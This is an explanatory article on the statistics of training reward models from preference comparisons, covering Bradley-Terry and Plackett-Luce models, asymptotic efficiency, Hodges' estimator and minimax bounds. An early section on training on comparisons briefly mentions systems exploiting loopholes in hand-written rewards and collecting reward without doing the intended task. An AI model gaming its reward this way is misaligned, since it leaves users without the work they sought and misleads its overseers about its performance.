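# How much asymptotic optimality results tell us about real reward model training

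## Reward models, preference data and the kinds of guarantee

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

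Preference learning theory is the part of statistics that studies how well a method can recover scores from comparisons. Many of its theorems show that a method is "optimal", meaning that it has the smallest possible error either as the data grow without limit or in the worst case. A developer, however, has a fixed number of comparisons, from raters who may not choose in the way the theorem assumes. How useful the theorem is to that developer depends on several further premises, most of them about the data and the raters.

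### Training on comparisons

Developers learn rewards from comparisons because, for most of what a chatbot does, nobody can write the reward down. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe how systems exploit loopholes in hand-written rewards, collecting reward without doing the intended task. They also point out that learning the reward before training the policy (the language model regarded as a rule for choosing responses) lets developers train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and evaluate it on its own. This separation also lets statisticians treat reward modelling as an estimation problem.

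A reward model starts as a language model that already follows instructions. The language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its last layer uses this to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually replace that last layer with a linear layer that has a single output. The new layer turns the hidden state at the final token of the response into one number, the score.

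Raters supply choices and not scores, so training needs a choice model, an assumed rule linking scores to the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

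P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The training loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of tides, and the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude equal to the predicted probability of the choice the rater didn't make,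 which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B.

In the same example, one comparison reveals little. If raters really prefer A 73% of the time, even perfect scores leave an average loss of 0.58 on this pair, because 27% of the labels favor B. Equal scores, which express no knowledge of the preference, give 0.69. Even with a preference of nearly three to one, perfect scores therefore lower the average loss by only 0.11 per comparison.

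Minimising the average loss over a dataset gives the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable, known as the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE). Real training only approximates the MLE, so theorems about the exact MLE do not directly describe the model a developer ends up with. Lambert reports that developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calls it unrealistic to assume that a neural network reaches the global minimum of the loss.

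Sun and colleagues also give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed underlying score. Each rater adds a personal bias to the score of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The formula results if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, so it is partly an assumption about how raters disagree. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the result is a different choice model, due to Thurstone.

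Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates new responses that no rater has compared, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the initial policy.

### How much data, and from whom

Preference datasets span about three orders of magnitude. Nvidia's HelpSteer3, on which *RRC* (2026) trains its reward models, is near the bottom with 40,500 labelled comparisons. The reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, used 33,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, trained on 15 million pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, then fine-tuned on human preference sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the largest set here, for *Skywork-Reward-V2*,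 by selecting 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million.

Humans labelled only a small part of that last collection. Liu and colleagues started with about 80,000 pairs, used both human annotators and language models to expand the set to roughly a million, and filtered and labelled the rest automatically. Price partly explains this. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that AI labels have lower noise but higher bias than human labels. The difference matters for any theorem about growing datasets, because adding comparisons averages out noise but doesn't reduce a bias they share.

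Preference reward models no longer supply all the reward in language-model training. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers reward the policy for passing the check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes this as the main route to stronger mathematical and logical reasoning, while learned reward models are used for open-ended prompts. AI judges now compete with reward models on those prompts. A judge is a language model that assesses a response in words, often against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model to judge as well as to write, and reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it needed only a minimal set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided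 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several other large models, though the companies only partly document them.

Scalar reward models, which have a single output, remain in use alongside these. According to Lambert, the last stage of DeepSeek's R1 recipe combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that their scalar models, with at most 8 billion parameters, beat the generative judges they tested. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives the Bradley-Terry loss on a fixed dataset as the standard recipe, with labels from human annotators, a prompted language model or both. The statistical problem of recovering scores from choices is the same whether a human or an AI makes them.

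### Estimators, n and d

An estimator is a rule that turns a dataset into a guess at an unknown quantity. If 100 raters compare the same two responses and 73 choose A, the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of the score gap is log(73/27), or 0.99. The sample size, n, is the number of comparisons, and the dimension, d, is the number of parameters the estimator fits. An estimator is consistent if, for any margin of error, the probability that the estimate is off by more than that margin goes to zero as n grows.

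Both n and d are harder to count than they seem. Raters for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs share a prompt and overlap in their responses, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. Lambert notes that mixing them freely into the dataset made the reward model overfit.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the hidden state is fixed and only the final linear layer is trained. For Llama 3.1 8B, a common starting model, d (the number of trained parameters) is then 4,096, so the 40,500 comparisons in HelpSteer3 come to about ten per parameter. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, which for this model means 8 billion parameters and about one comparison for every 200,000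 of them.

Repeated comparisons can't make up the shortfall either. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, with each chatbot appearing in more than 26,000. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from how closely its hidden state resembles those of other responses.

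### Three kinds of guarantee

A limit statement describes what happens as the sample size n grows without end. Consistency is one such statement, and asymptotic efficiency is a stronger one, in which the estimator's variance reaches the smallest value the model allows as n grows. Neither property constrains the result on any particular dataset. For example, a rule could score every response zero until the dataset reaches a billion comparisons and compute the MLE from then on. This rule would be consistent and asymptotically efficient wherever the MLE is, but useless on every dataset described above. Theorems of this kind often include the phrase "for sufficiently large n". Sun and colleagues use it in the informal version of their convergence theorem for neural-network reward models, without specifying how large n must be.

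A worst-case rate compares a method with every possible competitor, based on the problem in some class on which each method's expected error is largest. The class might be all linear score functions whose coefficients stay below a certain size. The smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve is the minimax error. A method is minimax rate-optimal if its worst-case error shrinks with n as fast as the minimax error does, up to a constant factor. Because of that factor, two rate-optimal methods can need very different amounts of data. If one has a worst-case error of 1/√n and another 10/√n, the second needs a hundred times as many comparisons to guarantee the same error, about four million instead of 40,500. The hardest problem in the class may also look nothing like the developer's, in which case ranking methods by worst-case error could overrate or underrate a method.

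A finite-sample bound is an inequality on the error that holds at a stated n, with a stated probability. A typical one has the form

error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), with probability at least 1 − δ,

where δ is the allowed chance of failure and C is a constant that does not depend on n. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for linear rewards, alongside a worst-case rate and a comparison of asymptotic variances. The error in their bound is the root-mean-square error in the score gaps of the compared pairs. With d = 4,096, n = 40,500 and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to 0.32. If C were 1, the bound would be a third of the gap in the tides example, which is useful to know. If C were 10 the bound would be 3.2, and a score gap of 3.2 is the difference between a coin flip and a 96% preference. The inequality would still be true, and it would rule out almost nothing.

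The guarantees are related and easy to confuse. A finite-sample bound that falls to zero as n grows implies consistency. If no method can beat that bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case, the bound also implies rate-optimality. The reverse implications do not hold, and consistency alone implies nothing about the error at 40,500 comparisons.

### The inference from "optimal" to "good here"

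A developer needs six premises to conclude that a provably optimal method will produce a good reward model from the available comparisons.

1. The guarantee applies at this n. A property that holds only in the limit, or beyond some unstated sample size, may not have taken hold yet.
2. Its constants are small. Otherwise the bound may be true and empty, or a method with a worse rate may win at every sample size the developer could afford.
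3. The dimension d is small beside n, on a count of d that fits the network actually trained.
4. The choice model is right: for some set of scores, raters choose with the probabilities that the model assigns.
5. The comparisons were well chosen. They have to represent the responses that the policy will produce in training, a property known as coverage.
6. The quantity bounded is the one that matters. A theorem may limit the error in score gaps on the dataset's own pairs, while the developer wants a policy that gives good responses.

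A proof can help with some of these premises. If a finite-sample bound has an explicit constant, the developer can calculate whether it is informative at their sample size. But no proof about an estimator can show that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, or that the responses already compared resemble those the policy will later generate. The following sections test the premises, beginning with what asymptotic efficiency implies at a fixed sample size.

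## What asymptotic efficiency says at a fixed sample size

Zhu and colleagues recommend one method of fitting a reward model to ranked responses over another because it is asymptotically more efficient. This claim is about the limit of infinite data. It helps a developer with 40,500 comparisons only if the estimator already behaves nearly as it would in that limit, and how close it comes can depend on the unknown scores.

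### Fisher information and the efficiency bound

Fisher information measures how well data can tell nearby values of an unknown parameter apart. Formally, it is the expected curvature of the log likelihood at the true value, meaning minus its expected second derivative. For one Bradley-Terry comparison, the log likelihood of a score gap z is log σ(z) if the rater chooses A and log σ(−z) if the rater chooses B. Both have the second derivative −p(1 − p), where p = σ(z) is the probability of choosing A. The information in n independent comparisons of the same pair is therefore

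n × p(1 − p).

One comparison provides 0.25 units of Fisher information about the reward gap when raters are evenly split, 0.197 when 73% prefer A, and only 0.0099 when 99% do. When nearly every rater gives the same answer, the answers reveal little about how large the gap is.

By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimator (one that is right on average) can have a variance below 1 divided by the information. If 73% of raters prefer A, 100 comparisons provide 19.7 units of information, so the lower bound on the variance is 0.051, or a standard deviation of 0.23 on a gap of about 1. With many parameters, the information is a matrix, and its inverse replaces the reciprocal.

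The information in one observation is I(θ) when the true parameter value is θ. An estimator is asymptotically efficient if, for every θ, n times its variance approaches 1/I(θ) as the sample size n grows. Under standard conditions, the MLE has this property.

Methods with the same rate of convergence can differ in efficiency. Spectral methods, for example, estimate scores from a matrix of win rates without maximising a likelihood. According to *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022), earlier work showed that one such method has a sample complexity of the optimal order but a larger asymptotic variance than the MLE. In large samples, its error therefore shrinks at the same rate as the MLE's but remains larger.

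### The order of the quantifiers

Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, argues that the usual definition of efficiency doesn't express what people mean by the word. Huber, a founder of robust statistics, traces the fault to the order of two phrases, "for every θ" and "there is a sample size". The usual definition is pointwise:

*For every tolerance ε and every true value θ, there is a sample size n₀ beyond which n × (mean squared error) < 1/I(θ) + ε.*

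Here n₀ may depend on θ, the unknown value being estimated, so a developer cannot work out n₀. At any sample size, the estimator may still be very bad for some true values of θ. Huber concludes that we can never know whether an estimator with only this property is any good, "however large n is".

Exchanging the two phrases gives a uniform definition:

*For every tolerance ε, there is a sample size n₀ beyond which n × (mean squared error) < 1/I(θ) + ε at every true value θ.*

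Now one n₀ has to serve for all values of θ, so a developer could in principle find it before seeing any data.

### Hodges' estimator

The statistician Joseph Hodges constructed the estimator that is the standard example of how the two definitions differ. The data are n independent observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. Each observation carries one unit of information, and the sample mean has a mean squared error of exactly 1/n. In Huber's version, Hodges' estimator keeps the sample mean if its absolute value is at least n^(−1/4), and halves it otherwise.

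The threshold shrinks as n grows, but the random error in the sample mean, about n^(−1/2), shrinks faster. If θ is not zero, the threshold eventually drops well below |θ|. From then on the estimator nearly always keeps the sample mean, so its variance is 1/n. If θ is zero, the sample mean nearly always falls inside the threshold and the estimator halves it, which cuts the variance to 1/(4n). The estimator is therefore efficient at every θ by the pointwise definition, and at zero its variance is a quarter of the bound, which statisticians call superefficiency.

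At a fixed sample size, Hodges' estimator can be much less accurate than the sample mean. With n = 10,000, the threshold is 0.1 and the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.01. A true θ of 0.05 is five standard deviations below the threshold, so the estimator almost always halves the sample mean and gives about 0.025. Its squared bias is 0.000625 and its variance is 0.000025, so its mean squared error is 0.00065, which is 6.5 times the sample mean's 0.0001.

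More data do not remove the problem. At half the threshold, the ratio of the two errors is approximately

√n/16 + 1/4,

which comes to about 63 when n = 1,000,000. The troublesome value of θ has moved by then, from 0.05 to 0.016. If θ had stayed at 0.05, the threshold would have dropped below it once n passed 160,000, and at a million observations the estimator would match the sample mean. For θ = 0.01 that takes more than 100 million observations. Every nonzero θ has its own n₀, and these grow without limit as θ approaches zero.

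This is why the uniform definition excludes the estimator. With a tolerance of 0.5, some θ violates the inequality at every sample size above about 400, because the ratio at half the threshold passes 1.5 there and keeps rising. No single n₀ therefore works for every θ. The sample mean satisfies the uniform definition at every n.

Huber thinks even the uniform version needs changing, because an estimator can have an infinite expected squared error at every n while its limiting distribution has a finite variance. He has long-tailed data in mind, but the Bradley-Terry MLE has the same problem. If every rater who compares A with B chooses A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows, and the estimate is infinite. The chance of this is about two in a hundred trillion with 100 raters and a true preference of 73% for A, but 35% with ten raters and a true preference of 90%.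 Huber proposes capping each error at some fixed size before averaging.

Hodges built his estimator as a counterexample, but statisticians have since recommended methods that share its flaw. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, examine regression methods that set some coefficients to exactly zero. Advocates of these methods had proved an "oracle property", meaning that in the limit the estimator does as well as if the zero coefficients were known in advance. Leeb and Pötscher prove that if a method finds the zero coefficients with probability approaching one, n times its worst-case mean squared error grows without bound. For ordinary least squares, the same quantity stays bounded.

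They also measured the effect in simulations of SCAD, a well-known method of this type. In its inventors' simulation, SCAD had beaten least squares on a regression with eight coefficients, five of them exactly zero, but this was the one set of coefficients that favored the method. Leeb and Pötscher repeated the test with the five zeros moved slightly away from zero, by amounts proportional to 1/√n. SCAD's worst error was then about twice that of least squares at 60 observations and about three times at 960.

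A developer could have the same problem with a reward model that drops features whose weights look negligible. Dropping features helps when the weights are either zero or clearly large, but does harm when some are small but nonzero, and the limit theorem does not reveal this harm. Leeb and Pötscher quote Jaroslav Hájek, who wrote in 1971 that limits that are not uniform may have properties "not even approximately true for any finite n". Leeb and Pötscher expect shrinking estimates to help when there are many parameters relative to the data, and do not object to it in general.

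### Missing remainder terms

Uniformity guarantees that a single n₀ exists, but its value may be unknown. Huber points out that in most of mathematics, an asymptotic result is an expansion, and the first omitted term indicates the size of the error. He complains that statistical theorems usually give only the limit, with no remainder term, "however crude". A reader then can't tell whether the result applies at the sample size in hand.

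Even when an expansion exists, it can be misleading. Le Cam (1990), in *Maximum Likelihood*, gives an example that uses the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Experimenters give a drug to rats at three known doses, ten rats per dose, and record which rats respond. The only unknown is a number α that shifts the response curve. In preference terms, this is like estimating one response's score from 30 comparisons, ten against each of three responses whose scores are known.

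Le Cam, who did much to build the modern theory of asymptotic efficiency, reports mean squared errors multiplied by the Fisher information, so a value of 1 matches the Cramér-Rao bound. Each column is for a different true probability of a response at the middle dose.

| Estimator | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| Minimum logit | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Berkson-Hodges | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

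The minimum logit method converts the response rate at each dose into log odds and fits them by weighted least squares. Berkson and Hodges designed their estimator to have nearly the smallest possible worst-case error. Both estimators can have a ratio of error to the bound below 1 because the bound applies only to unbiased estimators. At 0.85, the MLE's error is 40% larger than that of minimum logit and 50% larger than that of the Berkson-Hodges estimator. These figures understate the MLE's error because the MLE is infinite whenever all 30 rats respond or none do, and Berkson and Hodges replaced the infinite values with 3.37 before averaging.

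In the usual expansion, each of these ratios is 1 plus a term of order 1/n plus a remainder. The 1/n term is smallest for the MLE, which suggests that the MLE is best. Le Cam remarks that this amounts to concluding that 127 is less than 85. One possible cause is that the neglected remainder is large when n is 30. Another is that authors usually remove most of the bias from the competing estimators before comparing them, and that bias is the source of the estimators' advantage.

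This evidence doesn't justify switching to minimum logit, though. Le Cam adds that if experimenters spread the rats over many doses, with only a few at each, the MLE remains consistent and minimum logit does not. Minimum logit does better with ten observations per dose, but in this second design its error would not vanish however many rats were added. A preference dataset resembles the second design, because most pairs of responses are compared only once.

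Some of Le Cam's other examples are worse for maximum likelihood. In one, due to Neyman and Scott, each of many objects is measured twice. Each object has its own unknown mean, and all the measurements share one unknown variance. As the number of objects grows, the MLE of the variance converges to half the true value. The number of unknown means grows with the data, as the number of scores would in a preference dataset if every response had its own free score. In another, adapted from Bahadur, the MLE is inconsistent, but adding heavy random noise to every observation makes it consistent.

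A Bradley-Terry model with fixed features and few parameters is well behaved enough to avoid these two failures, but its estimates can still be infinite. Le Cam advises starting with a crude but reliable estimate, then using theory to refine it without undoing what it established. He also tells people who use asymptotic arguments to "not forget to let your number of observations tend to infinity".

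### Checking the approximation at the actual sample size

The MLE still often performs well, and there is a good reason for this. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, agrees with the critics about limit theorems, quoting Le Cam's judgment that they are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". But he argues that the familiar properties of the MLE depend on the shape of the log likelihood, not on n going to infinity.

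If the log likelihood is exactly quadratic in the parameters, with the same curvature K for every dataset, then the MLE is normally distributed around the true value with variance 1/K (or the inverse of K, if K is a matrix). The proof doesn't require a large sample or independent observations. If the log likelihood is only close to quadratic over the range where the estimate is likely to fall, the conclusion holds approximately. So the developer can check whether the log likelihood of the actual dataset is close to quadratic over that range, instead of asking whether n is large.

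This is easy to check in the Bradley-Terry model, where the parameter is the reward gap between A and B. A quadratic log likelihood falls by exactly 2 when the parameter moves two standard deviations from its best value in either direction. When 73 of 100 raters choose A, the actual log likelihood falls by nearly that much, 1.86 on the high side and 2.13 on the low side. When 9 of 10 raters choose A, it falls by 1.19 and 3.33, so the data are compatible with much larger gaps than the usual error bar would suggest. The same theorem covers both datasets, so only the shape of the likelihood shows that the normal approximation is good for the first and poor for the second.

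Geyer's general check is a simulation method called the parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits the model, generates many artificial datasets from it, refits the model to each, and compares the spread of the new estimates with what the theory predicts. For the dataset with 9 choices out of 10, this would expose the problem, since 35% of the artificial datasets would give an infinite estimate. In an example from genetics, Geyer found that the usual theory was not quite accurate with 500 individuals and needed a correction for bias. With 2,000 individuals, the bootstrap could not improve on the usual theory.

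The check can mislead if it simulates only one set of true coefficients. SCAD looked good because its inventors did this, so the analyst has to try a range of true values around the estimate. Geyer recommends a double bootstrap, which covers such a range by simulating again from each refitted model. The check also can't show whether real raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the artificial raters follow it by construction. Refitting a final linear layer many times takes little compute, but refitting the whole network requires a full training run each time.

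Spokoiny's *Parametric estimation. Finite sample theory* (2011) supplies the remainder terms that Huber found missing. For a fixed sample size n, it bounds the log likelihood above and below by quadratic functions near the best-fitting parameter value, and gives an explicit expression for the gap between them. These quadratics yield bounds on the estimator's error, with the classical efficiency results as a special case. The theory also allows the assumed model to be wrong; the bounds then describe the estimator's distance from the best-fitting parameter value.

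For independent observations, the relative error of the quadratic approximation is at most δ* × r/√n, where r is the distance from the best-fitting value in standard deviations and δ* is a constant that depends on the model. With d parameters, a typical estimate is about √d standard deviations away. If a developer trains only the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3, d is 4,096 and n is 40,500, so the bound is about 0.32 × δ*. Spokoiny's conditions require the relative error to be at most one half, so they hold if δ* is below about 1.6. The developer would have to calculate δ* from the features.

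The theory does not apply when the whole network is trained. Spokoiny requires a sample at least on the order of the number of parameters, and here there is one comparison for every 200,000 parameters. Each comparison adds information about one direction in parameter space, so 40,500 comparisons cover at most 40,500 of the 8 billion directions. The information matrix therefore has no inverse, so the efficiency bound does not give a minimum variance for estimators of the weights.

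### Full rankings against pairs

Ranked lists allow a test of asymptotic efficiency on a choice developers face. When a rater ranks K responses, the developer can fit the whole ranking at once or split it into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. OpenAI split the rankings for InstructGPT.

The model for whole rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry. The rater picks the best response with probability proportional to e raised to its score, then picks the best of those remaining in the same way, and so on. For three responses,

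P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C)).

Under this model the pairs within a ranking are not independent. If A beat B and B beat C, A must have beaten C. Splitting the ranking into pairs ignores this dependence but still gives consistent estimates, because each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores.

Zhu and colleagues derive the asymptotic variance of both estimators and conclude that the full-ranking MLE is more efficient. But their finite-sample bound is smaller for splitting, assuming that the constant C is similar in both bounds. Both have the form of the bound in the previous section, with an extra factor that depends on the largest score the model allows. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, this factor is about 9.5 for splitting whether K is 4 or 9. For the full ranking, it is about 874 when K is 4 and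 about 4,400 when K is 9.

Zhu and colleagues think the discrepancy probably comes from a loose analysis of the full-ranking estimator. An upper bound only limits how large an error can be, so a method with a high bound may still have a small error. Finite-sample bounds avoid the quantifier problem, but they can't rank two methods unless they are tight.

Their simulations support the asymptotic result. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings, and fitted both estimators with K = 4 and K = 9. Both converged, but the full-ranking MLE had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9. The conditions were easy, since the largest runs had 167 rankings per parameter and the artificial raters followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

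*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) gives formulas for the asymptotic variance of both estimators when every item has its own score and appears in many rankings. We can use these formulas to calculate how large the advantage is. If all the scores are equal, they simplify to the following values.

| | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in one ranking | 6 | 36 |
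| Independent comparisons with the same information | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Extra rankings that splitting needs to match the full MLE | 6% | 14% |
| True standard deviation after splitting, relative to one that assumes independent pairs | 1.29 | 1.83 |

The efficiency gain is modest, which agrees with Han and Xu's simulations, where splitting had a standard deviation "just slightly larger" than the full MLE's. They recommend splitting when an analyst needs error bars, because the exact variance of the full MLE requires a sum over all orderings of the list, which is 720 times as much work for eight items.

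A developer who splits rankings into pairs loses little accuracy in the estimates. The bigger risk is overconfidence, because counting the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine items as independent comparisons makes the error bars too narrow by a factor of 1.83.

Huber does think optimality results are useful for showing whether a procedure has "worthwhile potential for improvement". By that standard, a developer with rankings of four responses has little to gain from changing estimators, since the benefit is about the same as collecting 6% more rankings. Even this gain assumes that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. Huber recounts an example in which the statistician John Tukey showed that slight contamination of the data reverses an efficiency advantage of 12%.

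## What minimax optimality says about a particular dataset

Minimax guarantees can hold at every sample size, so they avoid the main weakness of asymptotic efficiency. They describe how each method performs on the hardest problem in some class, but a developer has only one problem, which may be much easier or may lie outside the class.

### Minimax risk

The risk of a method on a problem is its expected error, averaged over the datasets that the problem could produce. A "problem" here fixes everything the developer doesn't know, such as the true scores. For a class of problems and a sample size n,

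minimax risk = minimum over methods of (maximum over problems in the class of the risk).

A method is minimax if its largest risk equals this value. Rate-optimality, defined in the first section, allows a constant factor on top.

Minimax optimality can mean little for a particular problem, as a textbook example shows. Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and a developer wants to estimate p, the probability that a rater prefers A. The sample proportion has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/100, which reaches its maximum of 0.0025 at p = 0.5. The minimax estimator adds five imaginary votes for each response before taking the proportion, and its mean squared error is 0.0021 at every p.

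The minimax estimator is better than the sample proportion when between 29% and 71% of raters prefer A, and worse otherwise. If 95% of raters prefer A, the minimax estimator's error is more than four times that of the sample proportion. The sample proportion is the better choice for a developer whose comparisons are mostly lopsided, although it isn't minimax. Both estimators are rate-optimal, so rate-optimality doesn't help in choosing between them.

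### Bounds for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues prove minimax results for reward modelling when the score is linear:

r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a).

Here s is the prompt, a is the response, φ(s, a) is a fixed vector of d features taken from the hidden state, and θ is a vector of d unknown weights. Every feature vector has norm at most L and the weight vector has norm at most B, so every score lies between −LB and LB. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the comparisons are independent.

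Their estimator is the MLE restricted to weight vectors no longer than B. The restriction rules out the infinite estimates described in the previous section, but the developer has to know B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

root-mean-square error in score gaps ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

This is the finite-sample bound from the first section with one more factor written out. C is now a fixed number, whose value Zhu and colleagues do not give. The new factor, γ, is the curvature of the log likelihood for one comparison, p(1 − p), when the score gap is LB. As before, a comparison with small curvature gives little information about the weights. γ is 0.197 when LB is 1 and 0.0066 when LB is 5.

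The argument also covers training that stops slightly short of the maximum likelihood, though the bound then has a small extra term. For a score function that is not linear in its weights, such as a whole neural network, Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound, but it contains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove that term.

Their minimax theorem is about the policy. They prove that a policy that simply picks the response with the highest estimated score can fail at every n, so they analyse a pessimistic one. The pessimistic method considers every weight vector that the error bound allows. It works out each policy's expected score under the least favourable of these vectors, then chooses the policy for which this score is highest. If π* always gives the best response and π̂ is the pessimistic policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

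average of r(s, π*(s)) − r(s, π̂(s)) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) × ‖Σ^(−1/2) E[φ(s, π*(s))]‖.

The average is over prompts. The last factor measures coverage. Σ is a matrix that measures how much the features of the compared responses differ in each direction, and E[φ(s, π*(s))] is the average feature vector of the best responses. The factor is large if the best responses differ from others in a direction in which the compared responses seldom differ. For example, if the responses differ by one unit in some direction in only one comparison in 100, and the average feature vector is one unit long in that direction, the factor is 10.

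Zhu and colleagues prove the lower bound for the class of problems whose coverage factor is at most Λ. For every method, there is some problem in this class on which the policy's average score is at least c × Λ × √(d/n) below the best possible, where c is another unstated constant. The upper bound is also proportional to Λ × √(d/n), so they call the pessimistic method minimax-optimal up to constant factors.

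The two bounds match only if γ is treated as a constant. The upper bound contains a factor of 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of scores, and the lower bound does not contain this factor. The lower bound is proved using near-ties, where each prompt has two good responses, one of them rarely compared, and the method must work out which is slightly better. The gap between the two responses is proportional to 1/√n, so with a hundred times as much data, the gap used in the proof is a tenth as large. This construction does not show that widely spread scores make learning harder.

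The pessimistic method in the theorem also differs from what developers run. It needs the error bound, including the unknown C, as an input, and developers can't apply it directly to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving far from the initial policy plays a similar role.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose a developer trains the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so d is 4,096, and wants a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the score gaps. An error of that size turns a true preference of 73% into an estimate of 75%. If we set C to 1 and drop log(1/δ), which is only 3 when δ is 0.05, the bound guarantees this error once n reaches d / (γ² × 0.01).

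| LB | γ as stated | Comparisons, γ as stated | Comparisons, γ as in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 11 million | 37 million |
| 3 | 0.045 | 200 million | 67 billion |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 9 billion | 200 trillion |

The last column is there because the proof uses 2LB where the stated result has LB. Two scores between −LB and LB can differ by up to 2LB, so the stated version is guaranteed only if LB also bounds the differences between scores. The requirement also grows with the square of C, so every figure would be nine times as large if C were 3.

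The classical limit formula gives a much smaller number. In large samples, the mean squared error in the gaps is about d divided by the product of n and the average curvature. If the average curvature is 0.2, which corresponds to raters splitting about 73 to 27 on a typical pair, an error of 0.1 takes about 2 million comparisons.

Two steps in the proof account for the spread between 2 million and 9 billion. The first replaces the average curvature with the smallest possible one, which raises the figure to 62 million. The classical formula would give the same number if raters agreed 99.3% of the time on every pair, so that every gap was 5. The second step treats every label as if its noise could be as large as 1. In the classical formula, the variance of a label is p(1 − p), the same as the curvature, so the two partly cancel. Losing that cancellation multiplies the figure by another 1/γ,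 or about 150, which brings it to 9 billion.

Real datasets contain many kinds of pairs, and the curvature is far above its minimum on closely matched pairs. The classical formula accounts for this higher curvature, while the bound has to hold even if every pair is as lopsided as the assumptions allow.

HelpSteer3 has 40,500 comparisons. For a dataset of that size, the stated bound limits the error to 1.6 when LB is 1 and to 7.0 when LB is 3. But if no gap exceeds 6, a reward model that gives every response the same score has an error of at most 6. The bound of 7.0 therefore holds for the MLE but is weaker than a guarantee that requires no data.

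The actual error can be far below an upper bound, so this doesn't show that training fails at 40,500 comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model succeeded with 33,000 prompts, and the bound can't explain why. Even the classical formula gives an error of 0.71 at 40,500 comparisons, which is large compared with a typical gap of 1, so the looseness of the proof probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch between theory and practice. Counting all 4,096 parameters at full weight may also overstate the difficulty.

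Some of the looseness comes from the choice of error measure. If the true gap is 5 and the model estimates 6, the expected loss per comparison rises by only 0.0025. If the true gap is 0 and the estimate is 1, it rises by 0.12, about fifty times as much. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) measures this increase in loss instead of the error in the weights. Logistic regression is the same estimation problem as Bradley-Terry with linear scores. The paper gives sharp finite-sample guarantees when the features follow a normal distribution and the model is correct. But when the features are coin flips, the MLE's behaviour depends heavily on the direction of the true weights. A developer would need to know which case a language model's hidden states resemble.

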